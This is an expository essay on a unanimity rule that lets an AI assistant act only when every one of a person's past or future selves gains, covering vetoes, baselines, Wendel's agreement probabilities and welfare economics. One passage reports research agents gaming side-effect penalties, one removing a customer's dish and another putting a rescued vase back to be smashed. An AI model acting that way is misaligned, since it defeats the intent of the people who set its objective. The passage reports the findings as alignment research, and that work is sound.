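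One self can block nearly every policy. Suppose self $j$ has exactly the opposite preferences to self $i$, so that $V_j=a-bV_i$ with $b$ positive. Self $i$ accepts only policies it ranks at least as high as inaction, and self $j$ accepts only those that self $i$ ranks no higher than inaction. Both therefore accept only policies that self $i$ ranks level with inaction, and neither gains from these. A third self might still gain from one of them, for instance if self $i$ doesn't care which film the third self watches.

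A self opposed to all the others also closes that gap. If its total falls whenever a weighted sum of the others' totals rises, with every weight positive, then any policy that benefits one of the others and harms none will harm this self. In the running example, such a self could score each option as minus the sum of the other two selves' totals. Inaction would score −8, C −11 and D −10, so this self would veto both C and D.

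Believing Bob is an exact opponent of natural Bob, gaining 20 points for every 11 that natural Bob loses. Whenever an assistant has only two actions and each self scores them the same way at every step, any two selves that disagree about the actions are exact opponents. This is because policies then differ only in how often they take the second action, and one self wants it taken always while the other wants it taken never. Bob, the clickbait reader and the woman with the trainer are all in this position, so the rule recommends inaction in these cases in large part because the assistant has only two actions. An assistant with more kinds of action might find one on which the selves agree.

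### The odds of a change that pleases every self

A result from geometry gives a rough idea of how the number of selves trades off against the number of things an assistant can vary. Suppose the assistant can adjust its behaviour in $n$ independent ways, such as how often it suggests exercise and how much news it shows. Each self has a preferred direction of change, the mix of adjustments that would raise its total fastest. A small change in any direction less than 90 degrees from the preferred one also raises that self's total.

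Some small change therefore pleases every self exactly when all the preferred directions lie on the same side of a line through the starting point, or of a plane in three dimensions. *From bocce to positivity* (2014) explains that this is equivalent to the starting point lying outside the convex hull of the directions, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all.

The mathematician J. G. Wendel worked out the probability of this in the early 1960s. If the preferred directions of $k$ selves are independent and each is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, the probability that some small change pleases all of them is

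$$P(k,n)=2^{-(k-1)}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{k-1}{i}$$

In two dimensions, a straight line through the starting point separates the changes a self likes from those it dislikes. The lines of ten selves cut the plane into 20 slices. Suppose the lines are fixed and a coin toss decides which side of its line each self likes. The ten coins can fall in 1,024 ways, and all ten selves like a given slice in exactly one of them. So there is a slice that all ten like in 20 cases out of 1,024, or about 2 per cent. In higher dimensions the boundaries create more pieces, and counting them gives the formula.

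*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) restates the probability as the chance of at most $n-1$ heads in $k-1$ tosses of a fair coin.

| Selves | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 6% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.004% | 1% | 50% |

Agreement is certain when there are at least as many dimensions as selves, and has a 50 per cent chance when there are twice as many selves as dimensions. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that as the number of dimensions grows, agreement goes from likely to unlikely over a narrower range of ratios of selves to dimensions. With 100 dimensions, for example, 150 selves would almost always agree on some change, but 250 selves would do so less than 0.1 per cent of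 the time.

The formula holds under weaker assumptions than independence. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, require only that reversing the preferred directions of any of the selves leaves the joint probabilities unchanged, and that there is zero probability of any $n$ directions being linearly dependent. Three directions in space, for example, are linearly dependent if they lie in one plane. According to *Absorption probabilities of random walks without symmetry or general position* (2026), Wendel's original version already allowed this kind of statistical dependence between the selves. All the selves may therefore care equally strongly about the same issue, provided that a separate fair coin decides which side each takes.

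The second condition excludes exact opponents such as the two Bobs. Milder coincidences have a smaller effect. In three dimensions, three selves normally divide the possible changes into eight pieces, and agreement is certain. If their preferred directions happen to lie in one plane, there are only six pieces and the probability of agreement falls to 75 per cent.

The symmetry assumption is doubtful for real people. The selves of one person share a body, a family and a bank account, so they probably lean the same way on many questions. A result by Wagner and Welzl, reported in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021), implies that for independent draws from any one continuous distribution, the chance of agreement is at least as high as the formula gives, even if that distribution favours one direction. If ten selves each have a 90 per cent chance of wanting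 more of something and a 10 per cent chance of wanting less, they all agree about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent if each is equally likely to want either.

This reassurance depends on the selves being independent draws. If someone reacts against each former self, say by repeatedly starting and abandoning strict diets, the selves' preferred directions tend to point away from each other. The chance of agreement can then be lower than the formula gives, and it is zero if two selves prefer exactly opposite directions.

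The formula is also too generous to an assistant that starts from doing nothing, because it assumes that every adjustment can go either way. An assistant can send more reminders than none but not fewer. Each such limit acts like one more self with a veto. If the selves' preferences are symmetric in each dimension separately, the formula still holds with $k+n$ in place of $k$:

| Dimensions | Ten selves, changes in either direction | Ten selves, starting from doing nothing |
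|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% |

These figures are for an assistant that can combine its actions in any proportion. If it had to pick only one of ten actions, and each self were equally likely to like or dislike each action, the chance that at least one action pleased all ten selves would be about 1 per cent. Most of the rule's chances of recommending an action therefore come from compromise packages and lotteries.

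### Whether to build the system at all

Carroll and colleagues criticize their own rule as too cautious. They write that in many domains inaction may be the only policy that passes, and that the rule can recommend something else only if the disagreement between selves is "limited". This is a serious drawback because some systems are meant to change people. Their examples are educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Most people who have stuck with therapy can probably remember a time when they would have rejected it.

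They reply that if no action is unambiguously good, this may be a reason to consider "whether the system should be built at all". Their reasoning is that if only inaction passes, any system that changes a self's total makes at least one self worse off by existing. The reply is persuasive in Bob's case, because his assistant can only show him conspiracy theories and he loses little if nobody builds it.

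The personal trainer example is a harder test of the rule. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. The trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out, which would energise her. Tired Diana scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Energised Diana scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and wants to be nudged even when she will be tired and resent it. These scores are identical to Bob's, so the rule must give the same result and leave her on the couch.

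In Diana's case, though, doing nothing has a downside many people would recognise, since much of a trainer's job is to push you on days when you don't feel like it. Carroll and colleagues say one could argue that the energised Diana better represents her "higher self", but they also see a risk of paternalism if she simply doesn't want to be bothered. They use the two cases to argue that it may not be possible to identify the right behaviour from the scores alone. Anyone who thinks the assistant should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone needs further information to tell the cases apart. Adding up the points doesn't help, because whether the assistant nudges Diana or shows Bob conspiracy theories, one self loses 110 points and the other gains 200.

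When inaction is the only option every self accepts, the designer learns that the selves disagree but not whether the system is useless. It may be like Bob's, which has nothing good to offer, or like Diana's, which is valuable because it favors one self over another.

The reply looks weaker still when the stakes are higher. Suppose an app reminds a man to take the drugs that stop his body rejecting a transplanted kidney. In every state of mind but one, he ranks a life with the reminders far above a life without them. In the remaining state, he is so sick of being a patient that he scores the reminders and their consequences one point below doing nothing. The rule therefore stops the app from reminding him, and he may lose the kidney, just as he might if the app were never built.

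To decide whether to build the app, the designer must judge whether the resentful self's loss matters more than the other selves' gains. The rule was meant to make such comparisons between selves unnecessary. Carroll and colleagues accept part of this, since they add that this question shows how hard it is to avoid judging which influence is acceptable. Their reply is good advice for a designer, but it doesn't answer the charge that the rule is too cautious.

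*Constructive Alignment* proposes scaling requirements with a system's influence, which might avoid some of the needless inaction. Simple models of preference may be enough for systems with small, brief influence, but those that persist, adapt to the individual or change people greatly need stronger guarantees. A train timetable would then not have to satisfy every possible self of the traveller. But this would help little with Diana's trainer or the kidney app, because both work by influencing one person persistently.

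The designer could also give the assistant more to offer. Suppose Diana's trainer can do a household chore at each step, and both of her selves value each chore at 120 points on top of whatever else happens. A nudge with a chore gives energised Diana 220 points and tired Diana 20, which is more than the 10 tired Diana gets from inaction. Both selves accept the package, so Diana gets her workouts.

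The same offer would work on Bob, because his natural self was safe only while the assistant had nothing else he wanted. Pairing the conspiracy theories with a chore gives natural Bob 20 points instead of 10, so he no longer vetoes them. The chore alone also passes. Natural Bob much prefers it, but believing Bob prefers the package, so neither option dominates the other and the rule permits both.

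## Who holds a veto, and against which baseline

The chore changed the verdicts on Bob and Diana because it gave the assistant something new to offer. A designer can also change a verdict without changing the assistant or anyone's preferences. The two definitions let every listed self block a plan, but they don't specify which selves to list or which baseline those selves compare the plan with.

### Which selves count

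Carroll and colleagues give a veto to every reachable self. A self $\theta$ is reachable if at least one policy $\pi$ gives it some chance of existing at some step $t$:

$$P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi)>0$$

This list includes selves that the person will never become under the policy the assistant chooses. A designer could prefer a shorter list of only the selves that will exist, or a longer one that adds idealised selves nobody could become.

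The shorter list is circular, because the rule is supposed to decide what the assistant does, and what the assistant does determines which selves will exist. One fix is to test each policy separately and consult only the selves that could exist under that policy or under inaction. Suppose Bob's assistant has a third action, showing him fact-checks of conspiracy theories. Natural Bob scores a fact-check at 12, against 10 for doing nothing, and he stays natural Bob after seeing one. Believing Bob scores it at −150, against −100 for doing nothing. If every reachable self has a veto, believing Bob blocks the fact-checks, even though he would exist only if the assistant showed conspiracy theories, which natural Bob never allows. If the designer deleted that action from the software, believing Bob would become unreachable and the fact-checks would pass. So the availability of an action the assistant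 would never take can block another action that natural Bob, the only Bob who will ever exist, wants.

Consulting selves that will never exist still has some merit. Suppose an assistant keeps reordering a useless food supplement for a man who believes in it. It could show him the trial results but doesn't. He won't learn the truth whether the assistant reorders or does nothing, so nobody on the shorter list objects. On the longer list, the informed man he could have been has a veto. The supplement buyer's missing self knows more than he does, while believing Bob presumably knows less, and reachability doesn't capture that difference between the two cases.

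One could therefore try to consult an idealised self. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that we evaluate things as an ideal observer would, and Richard Brandt described such an observer as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach this state, and they leave unreachable selves out of their analysis. Like any other added self, an idealised self would make it harder for a plan to win unanimous acceptance, but also harder for another plan to dominate it.

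Both effects can occur together. Take three options from the running example and add an idealised self:

| Option | Self 1 | Self 2 | Idealised self |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (do nothing) | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 11 |

Without the third column, the rule chose C, which dominated D. With the idealised self included, the rule switches to D, because the idealised self vetoes C and its preference for D makes D efficient. Self 2 therefore loses a point to satisfy a self that will never exist.

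No behaviour can reveal the scores in that column, so the designer has to supply them. A designer who thinks a wise person would never gamble could ban gambling by adding a wise self to the list. Carroll and colleagues expect that including unreachable selves would only increase the number of difficult moral judgements a designer has to make.

### Selves that the action creates

A self that exists only if the assistant acts raises a different difficulty. For example, granting the wish of the man who longs to be a poet would create his poet self. It seems right to give such a self some say, since it has to live with the result. If a treatment left someone in permanent despair, we could not defend it by saying that the despairing self would not otherwise have existed.

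But some created selves have much weaker claims. A patient who wakes from an anaesthetic, sick and confused, may spend an hour wishing she had not had the operation. That self exists only because of the operation, yet under the rule it could block surgery that gives her another thirty years. The rule ignores how long a self lasts, so one that feels sick for an hour has the same veto as one that regrets the choice for half a lifetime.

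An argument about future people is a poor reason to dismiss all created selves. Some philosophers hold that nobody can be worse off than if they had never existed, because there would then have been nobody to be better off. But the same woman exists with or without the operation, and her nauseous self can rank the two lives even though it belongs to only one of them. A designer could instead ignore selves that last less than a day, which would deal with the anaesthetic, but this requires judging that some selves matter less than others, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

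### What counts as doing nothing

The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. Suppose someone has a night self who scrolls through a news feed and a morning self who has to get up.

| Option | Night self | Morning self |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | 2 | 5 |
| The feed as it runs now | 9 | 3 |
| The feed with a midnight cut-off | 6 | 6 |

If the baseline is no feed, the current feed fails because the morning self gets 3 instead of 5. The cut-off passes, and the rule recommends it. If the baseline is the current feed, the night self vetoes both the cut-off and removing the feed, so nothing changes. A company that adopted the rule only after launching its product could therefore keep a feed that the rule would have rejected before launch.

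Carroll and colleagues write that a policy should improve on "the status quo of the system not existing", but their formula compares it with a policy of doing nothing at every step. These baselines are equivalent for a system nobody has used yet, but not for one already in use. Someone who has followed a navigation app for ten years may own no map and have little sense of direction. If the app stops giving directions today, he is lost, whereas if it had never existed, he would have learned the roads. Almost any route it suggests is better than no directions, so under the formula the app gets credit for relieving a dependence that it created.

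Using a world in which nobody built the system as the baseline avoids this, but the assistant can no longer choose that world. When the baseline was inaction, at least one policy always passed Definition 9, because inaction tied with itself. With the new baseline, inaction and every other policy available to the assistant may fall short, so there may be no policy that passes.

Researchers who want AI agents to avoid needless damage face a similar choice of baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines in simulations where an agent is penalised for making the world differ from the baseline. The first was the state of the world at the start. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it, since eating changes the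 world irreversibly. The second was the world as it would have been had the agent never acted. An agent with this baseline earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put the vase back to be smashed, because in the baseline the vase was broken. The third, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, given everything the agent has done so far. Agents using this baseline with a suitable measure of damage avoided both behaviours.

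*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) suggests that each baseline assumes something about where the world's good order comes from. The source may be the initial state, processes already under way at the start, or processes that continually adjust to what the agent does, such as people responding to it.

The unanimity rule forbids only losses, so it gives an assistant no reason to smash the vase, but it may still permit a similar reversal. Suppose the assistant has raised the two selves from (4, 4) to (5, 6), with self 1's total first, and a plan worth (10, 4) then becomes available. The plan passes if it is measured against the original baseline, even though it takes back everything self 2 had gained. Self 2 can veto it under a stepwise baseline, which starts from (5, 6).

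For some systems, it is hard to say what inaction would be. A recommender has to put something at the top of the page, and a car at motorway speed can't safely do nothing. If a frightened patient asks a chatbot whether to call an ambulance, silence may well keep her at home. Carroll and colleagues advise more caution about influence wherever inaction is hard to define. That is sensible, but the rule can't be used to apply this advice, because without a baseline it doesn't identify a cautious option.

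### Inertia

An economic theory of uncertainty makes staying put the default on purpose. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, drops the usual assumption that a person can rank any two gambles. Instead of one set of probabilities, the person has a whole collection $\Pi$ of them, and prefers gamble $x$ to gamble $y$ only if its expected value is higher under every one:

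$$E_\pi[x]>E_\pi[y]\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

Here $\pi$ stands for a probability distribution, not a policy. Many pairs of gambles remain unranked, so Bewley adds the inertia assumption that a person gives up the status quo only for something she prefers to it.

Suppose a shopkeeper can take a stake in a product that will earn her 10 if it sells and lose her 5 if it doesn't. She can only narrow the chance of success to between 30 and 60 per cent. If that chance is $p$, her expected gain is $15p-5$, which runs from −0.5 to 4. She doesn't take the stake, because she might lose 0.5 in expectation. If she had inherited it, she would also refuse to give it away, because she might give up as much as 4 in expectation, so in either case she keeps what she started with.

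Each admissible probability in Bewley's test corresponds to a self in the unanimity rule. Bewley's test is stricter because an option must be better under every admissible probability, while Definition 9 accepts a plan that helps one self and leaves another no better or worse off.

Bewley treats inertia as an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not required by it. He accepts that someone choosing a plan for her whole life could just as rationally pick one she can't compare with her starting point. Without inertia, a person who chose haphazardly among unranked options might pay a little to swap A for B, again to swap B for C, and again to get back to A. Inertia prevents this because she swaps only when the new option is better on every view, and a series of such swaps can't lead back to A.

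He also asks what the status quo could be when someone plans a whole life in advance, and offers three answers. In the first, the status quo is whatever she had already planned, and inertia governs her response to options she had thought impossible. In the second, she makes a lifetime plan that uses certain new options only if every plan without them would be dominated. In the third, people make rough plans as they go and abandon one only when they judge that an improvement requires it. All three tie the baseline to a person's plans, and people plan around the tools they have, so for an assistant the baseline would often favour the system already in use. The night self's feed, for example, would be very hard to remove.

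### Path dependence and the vetoing committee

When the baseline is the person's current position, the order in which options come up can determine where she ends up, even if the selves' preferences stay the same. From (4, 4), the options (6, 5) and (5, 6) are both unanimous improvements. If (6, 5) comes up first and the assistant takes it, self 1 will veto a later move to (5, 6) because it would lose a point. If the assistant takes (5, 6) first, self 2 will veto a move to (6, 5) for the same reason. A company that controls the order can therefore steer the result by presenting its preferred option first.

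John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) presents this stickiness as harmless. In a committee that must agree unanimously, one member wants pepperoni pizza and another wants mushroom. The committee won't trade either pizza for the other, so it keeps whichever it has. An indifferent committee, by contrast, would swap back and forth. Wentworth argued that unanimous committees can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options. He thought they wasted nothing, and used them to describe financial markets, where traders never spontaneously redistribute wealth among themselves.

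Four years later he changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that vetoing members can do better by signing a contract. The two authors cast themselves as the committee:

| Member | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David's score | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David receive random offers to swap their pizza, and they accept one only if both prefer it to the pizza they have. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but if the offers come in the wrong order, their vetoes keep them where they are. So each agrees to give up his veto with some probability, and they set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before.

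Suppose without the contract they would finish with mushroom 40 per cent of the time, pepperoni 30 per cent and anchovy 30 per cent. If the contract moves ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, they finish with mushroom 30 per cent of the time and pepperoni 40 per cent. David's expected score rises from 1.9 to 2.0 and John's from 2.0 to 2.1.

The same reasoning applies to selves, and the gains can be much larger. Suppose (6, 5) and (5, 6) are equally likely to come up first. After (6, 5) the assistant can move to (5, 12), and after (5, 6) it can move to (12, 5). If each self keeps its veto, the selves block both moves and each expects 5.5. If both waive their vetoes in advance, each expects 8.5, and neither can end below 5.

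The unanimity rule as Carroll and colleagues define it would produce this arrangement without any contract, because it applies to complete plans from the start. Vetoes block the arrangement only if the designer reruns the rule after each step with the current position as the new baseline, since the self that is about to lose a point then rejects the rest of the plan. A moving baseline can therefore leave every self worse off than a fixed one would, although a fixed baseline lets the assistant take back what a self has gained.

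Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in their argument. Two members who disagree about which offers are likely may find no pair of probabilities that suits both, though they might then be able to bet with each other. Negotiations can break down. The members are also oddly inconsistent, since they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

Refusing to trade may not always reflect a failure to agree. Before having children, a woman might be equally happy with either of two possible children. Once one is born, she won't exchange that child for the other, whatever she is offered. Modelling her as a committee whose members each hold a veto describes her behaviour accurately, but it doesn't follow that she should have given up the right to refuse in advance.

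### Unanimity in politics

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments should need something close to unanimity to approve spending. Rae (1975) points out in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that Wicksell's principle applied to continuing a programme as well as to starting one. His baseline was therefore no spending, and opponents could end existing programmes. Rae thinks the American politician John C. Calhoun, who wanted each major interest to have a veto, also meant it to cover existing policy. Calhoun was defending the slaveholding South against tariffs that were already law, so a veto over new laws alone would have been little use to him.

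James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Under any other rule, the winners can harm the losers without compensating them. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that a rational person would want unanimity for all collective decisions if reaching agreement took no time or effort. For example, people who suffer from a factory's smoke could pay the owners to install a filter, and if the smoke did more damage than the filter cost, some payment would be acceptable to everyone.

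When a decision rule requires more people to agree, others' decisions harm each person less, and not at all at unanimity, but agreement takes more time and effort. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) restates this trade-off. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that people who don't yet know which side they will be on could all agree in advance to let majorities settle some questions.

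An assistant that knew every reward function wouldn't have to persuade anyone, so this reason for accepting less than unanimity seems to disappear. Unanimity would then suit selves better than citizens. But the argument also relies on the winners compensating the losers. Buchanan and Tullock hold that if no compensation could win everyone's consent, even with free negotiation, there was no real problem to fix. That is hard to believe of the man with the transplanted kidney, because his resentful self may want only an end to the reminders.

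Even when a deal would benefit everyone, a veto gives its holder a reason to hold out for more. Suppose the filter costs 100 and the smoke costs each of ten neighbours 30. If each pays 10, each comes out 20 ahead. One neighbour might refuse to sign unless the others pay her 150. The other nine would still gain by agreeing, since they would pay 250 in total for a filter worth 270 to them. If a second neighbour makes the same demand, the remaining eight would have to pay 400 for something worth 240 to them, so the deal fails and the smoke continues.

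Selves can hold out too if the assistant relies on what they report. Natural Bob had no reason to exaggerate his loss, but a self that stands to gain may benefit from exaggerating how good inaction is. If we add an option E, worth (4, 8), to the running example and leave out lotteries, the rule permits either C, worth (5, 6), or E. If self 2 falsely reports that inaction is worth 7 to it, C fails and the rule must choose E. If self 1 also falsely reports that inaction is worth 5 to it, E fails as well, so the assistant does nothing and both selves get 4. Only the present self can answer the assistant's questions, so only it can bargain this way.

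Critics of political unanimity mostly object that it protects whatever already exists. Rae notes that it would entitle a rich man to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while another person's sick child goes hungry. Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) similarly observes that under such a rule Marie Antoinette's opposition to the republic would have saved the French monarchy. Libertarians object too, and the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* quotes Murray Rothbard's charge that Buchanan and Tullock's rule is a "fallacious support for the status quo".

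A different baseline changes what the rule protects, but the rule still protects something. Wicksell's baseline would have exposed old programmes to a veto but left existing fortunes alone. Rae argues that it is impossible to give everyone a right of consent, and he quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who wrote that "government inaction is as much a choice of policy as government action". A person who objects to the present state of affairs has not consented to its continuing. Energised Diana, who scores every step of inaction at −100, has not consented to inaction either. The rule ensures only that no self is worse off than under a baseline that she detests.

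### A baseline with no AI

The choice of baseline matters most when every living person has a veto. Participants in an online forum debated a proposal for a very powerful AI that would act on behalf of all humanity. It could consider only changes that left everyone at least as well off as if nobody had built such an AI. The constraint was meant to protect minorities. Even if most people wanted heretics to suffer, the heretics could veto that, because they would be better off with no AI.

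Two people can be enough to veto every policy an AI might follow. Suppose a zealot believes that any being powerful enough to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and he would rather have no AI than let an immoral one decide the world's fate. A heretic would rather have no AI than be punished, so she vetoes any policy that punishes her. The zealot vetoes every other policy, even one where the AI switches on and then does nothing, because he believes it would be neglecting its duty.

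One participant replied that hostile people can usually be compensated. Suppose a machine can make twenty cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic, and the fanatic minds each cake a heretic gets as much as he enjoys one of his own. If each heretic gets one cake and the fanatic gets eleven, the fanatic still comes out two cakes ahead after subtracting the heretics' nine, so everyone benefits. But he gets the largest share because he is the most hostile. The zealot would not change his mind for any number of cakes.

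Another suggestion was to move the baseline to a world in which the AI exists but does nothing. The zealot can then no longer complain that somebody built it. The reply was that a second zealot might accept this baseline, because he thinks an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything, but still object to every action that doesn't include the punishment.

The debate then turned to whether to ignore any wish that others should suffer. This would stop some zealots from blocking every option, but people who wish no one harm can also block every option. Suppose ancient builders pulled down one temple and used its stones for another, which later fell too. One believer thinks it a sacred duty to rebuild the first temple from those stones, and another thinks the same of the second. If each would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty, at least one of them will veto any proposed AI,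 because the same stones can't be used for both temples.

The participant who raised these objections preferred to give each person a special say over other people's preferences about her. The heretic could then reject the zealot's demand, and the zealot would have no such power over her refusal. This would be hard to apply to the selves of one person, because almost everything one self wants concerns a body and a future that the others share.

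## Judging welfare from a person's conflicting choices

In the examples so far, the assistant knew how every self scored every outcome. Economists usually know only what people choose, and the same person often chooses differently when the circumstances change. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) based a welfare criterion directly on such choices, without asking what the person really wants.

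They split a choice situation into a menu of options and a frame. The frame is any circumstance that may affect the choice but that a planner choosing on the person's behalf would treat as irrelevant, such as the time of day or which option is the default. Each frame plays the part of a self. A person unambiguously chooses $x$ over $y$ if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

$$x\,P^*\,y\iff y\notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every }(X,d)\text{ with }x,y\in X$$

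Here $X$ is the menu, $d$ is the frame and $C(X,d)$ is the set of options she is willing to choose. If $x\,P^*\,y$, the planner concludes that $x$ is better for her. An option is efficient if there is no other option on the menu that she unambiguously chooses over it. The criterion has no baseline, so it resembles the efficiency step of the unanimity rule without the step that gives each self a veto.

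### An example with two frames

Some people will pay more for a product after seeing a high number, even an irrelevant one, but their choices are consistent as long as the number stays the same. Suppose a woman has 30 euros and wine costs 5 euros a bottle. After seeing a low number, she values a first bottle at 6 euros, a second at 3 and a third at 1. After seeing a high number, she values each bottle twice as much. The table shows the value of the wine plus the money she has left.

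| Bottles bought | Low number | High number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 31 | 37 |
| 2 | 29 | 38 |
| 3 | 25 | 35 |

She buys one bottle in the first frame and two in the second. In both frames she prefers one bottle to none, and prefers either one or two to three. The criterion therefore rules out buying none or three but doesn't rank one against two. It also puts the value of the second bottle to her at between 3 and 6 euros. At a price of 2 euros she should buy it and at 7 she shouldn't, but at 5 the criterion doesn't determine whether she should.

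### Why the relation has no cycles

Unambiguous choices can't form a cycle, even though the definition doesn't require anyone to choose sensibly. Suppose a person unambiguously chose $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, and $c$ over $a$. If she were offered all three, she couldn't choose $b$, because $a$ is available, or $c$, because $b$ is, or $a$, because $c$ is. She would have to choose nothing, but Bernheim and Rangel assume that people choose something from every menu. The same argument rules out longer cycles.

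The proof depends on knowing what she chooses from the larger menu. If an economist sees only choices between pairs, and she picks $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$, the relation forms a cycle. If she then picks $a$ from all three, the cycle disappears, because she has chosen $a$ with $c$ available. She still unambiguously chooses $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$, but $a$ and $c$ are unranked. With Pareto dominance across fixed reward functions, $a$ would always dominate $c$ if $a$ dominated $b$ and $b$ dominated $c$.

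Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no criterion can rank more pairs than theirs without contradicting one of the person's choices. If another criterion ranks $x$ above $y$ and theirs does not, then the person chose $y$ on some occasion when $x$ was available, and the other criterion implies that this choice was inferior.

If we respect every choice a person makes, an option can be efficient on a menu from which she never picks it. Someone might take strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but take nothing when there are thirty. On the large menu, taking strawberry and taking nothing are both efficient. Perhaps she wanted no jam, or perhaps thirty flavours overwhelmed her, and her choices don't show which.

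### Selves at different dates

If every frame can occur with every menu, and the person maximises some reward function in each frame, then she unambiguously chooses $x$ over $y$ exactly when $x$ has the higher reward in every frame. This is strict Pareto dominance, as with the wine. Selves at different dates don't meet the first condition, because nobody can choose today what to consume yesterday. Bernheim and Rangel therefore treat the whole sequence in which decisions come up as the frame.

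Suppose someone counts immediate rewards in full and all later ones at half. She can have 3 at date 1 or 8 at date 3. If she can commit herself at date 1, she takes the 8, which is worth 4 to her then. Now suppose she can't commit, and at date 2 she will also be able to take 5. She would take the 5, since the 8 would still be worth only 4 to her. Foreseeing this at date 1, she values waiting at 2.5 and takes the 3. She has now chosen both the 3 and the 8 when the other was available, so the criterion leaves them unranked.

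If the person's self at each date cares only about the present and future, a Pareto comparison ranks the 8 above the early reward. The three selves score the 8 at 4, 4 and 8, and the early reward at 3, 0 and 0. The opposite can also happen. If the choice is between 10 at date 1 and 1 at date 3, the self at date 3 prefers the 1, so neither option Pareto-dominates the other. But the person takes the 10 however the decisions are arranged, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks it higher.

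Their general result covers people who count a reward $k$ dates away at $\beta\delta^k$, where $\beta$ and $\delta$ are fractions. The example used $\beta=1/2$ and, for simplicity, $\delta=1$. If consuming nothing has a value of zero, such a person unambiguously chooses plan $c$ over plan $c'$ exactly when

$$\sum_{k\ge0}(\beta\delta)^k u(c_k)\;>\;u(c'_0)+\beta\sum_{k\ge1}\delta^k u(c'_k)$$

where $u(c_k)$ is the value of what she consumes $k$ dates after the first. The left side applies $\beta$ again for every date of delay, and the right side applies it only once. With daily decisions, $\beta=0.95$ and $\delta=1$, a reward 30 days away counts for 21 per cent on the left and 95 per cent on the right. Few long-term plans can pass such a test. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement.

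They also question the usual assumption that later selves don't care about the past. In Carroll and colleagues' model, later Alice scores last month's salads, but none of her choices could reveal that score. One response is to count only decisions that settle the whole plan at one date, and to call a plan efficient only if it stays efficient whatever later selves think of the past. For an ordinary budget, only the first self's favourite plan passes this test. Any other plan might be dominated, because the later selves might also prefer that favourite once their unknown views of the past are counted. The first self therefore decides everything, but only because it has no past, so economists aren't missing any of its preferences.

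### When almost everything is efficient

The wine buyer's choices ruled out half her options, but Mandler (2008), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, shows that the criterion can be much less useful when many people divide goods among themselves. His relation differs slightly from Bernheim and Rangel's because $x$ can beat $y$ even if the person is sometimes willing to take either. This makes improvements easier to find, which makes his conclusion harder to reach.

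One of his examples is the endowment effect, in which people ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. Here the frame is what the person already has. Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Ben, hold parking permits. Ann would pay at most 3 euros for another permit and sell one for no less than 7. Ben would pay at most 5 and sell for no less than 9. Neither will sell to the other, because each asks more than the other would pay. If these prices stay the same whatever they own, every division of the permits and money between them is efficient.

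Now suppose each permit Ann uses puts a car outside Ben's window, which costs him 1 euro. Economists would normally expect such a side effect to require a tax or some other correction. Ben would now pay up to 6 for one of Ann's permits, but she still won't sell for less than 7, so the division remains efficient. If Ann and Ben had each valued another permit at 6, whether buying or selling, the side effect would have raised Ben's offer to 7 and made a sale worthwhile.

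Mandler's theorem generalises the example. Each person has a range of prices at which she would neither buy nor sell. If one set of prices lies strictly inside everyone's range, the division of goods is efficient. If the ranges also change continuously, those prices stay inside everyone's range after a small change in who has what, so all nearby divisions are efficient too.

With $I$ people and $L$ goods, the possible divisions form a space of $L(I-1)$ dimensions, because the last person gets whatever the others leave. In standard theory, the efficient divisions form a set of only $I-1$ dimensions. For two people and two goods, this set is a curve inside a rectangle. Mandler proves that the efficient divisions typically fill a region with as many dimensions as the whole space, apart from exceptions on its edge that take up no volume. For ten people and five goods, the region has 45 dimensions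 instead of nine.

The theorem assumes that some efficient division exists, that people can always gain from some change, that a mixture of two improvements is also an improvement, and that the price ranges vary smoothly. Its most demanding condition is that each person's frames imply different relative prices for all the goods. An endowment effect for every good except money meets this condition. If the frames are numbers people see before choosing, there must be at least as many frames as goods. Present bias doesn't meet the condition when there are many dates, because the selves disagree only about how to weigh the present against the future.

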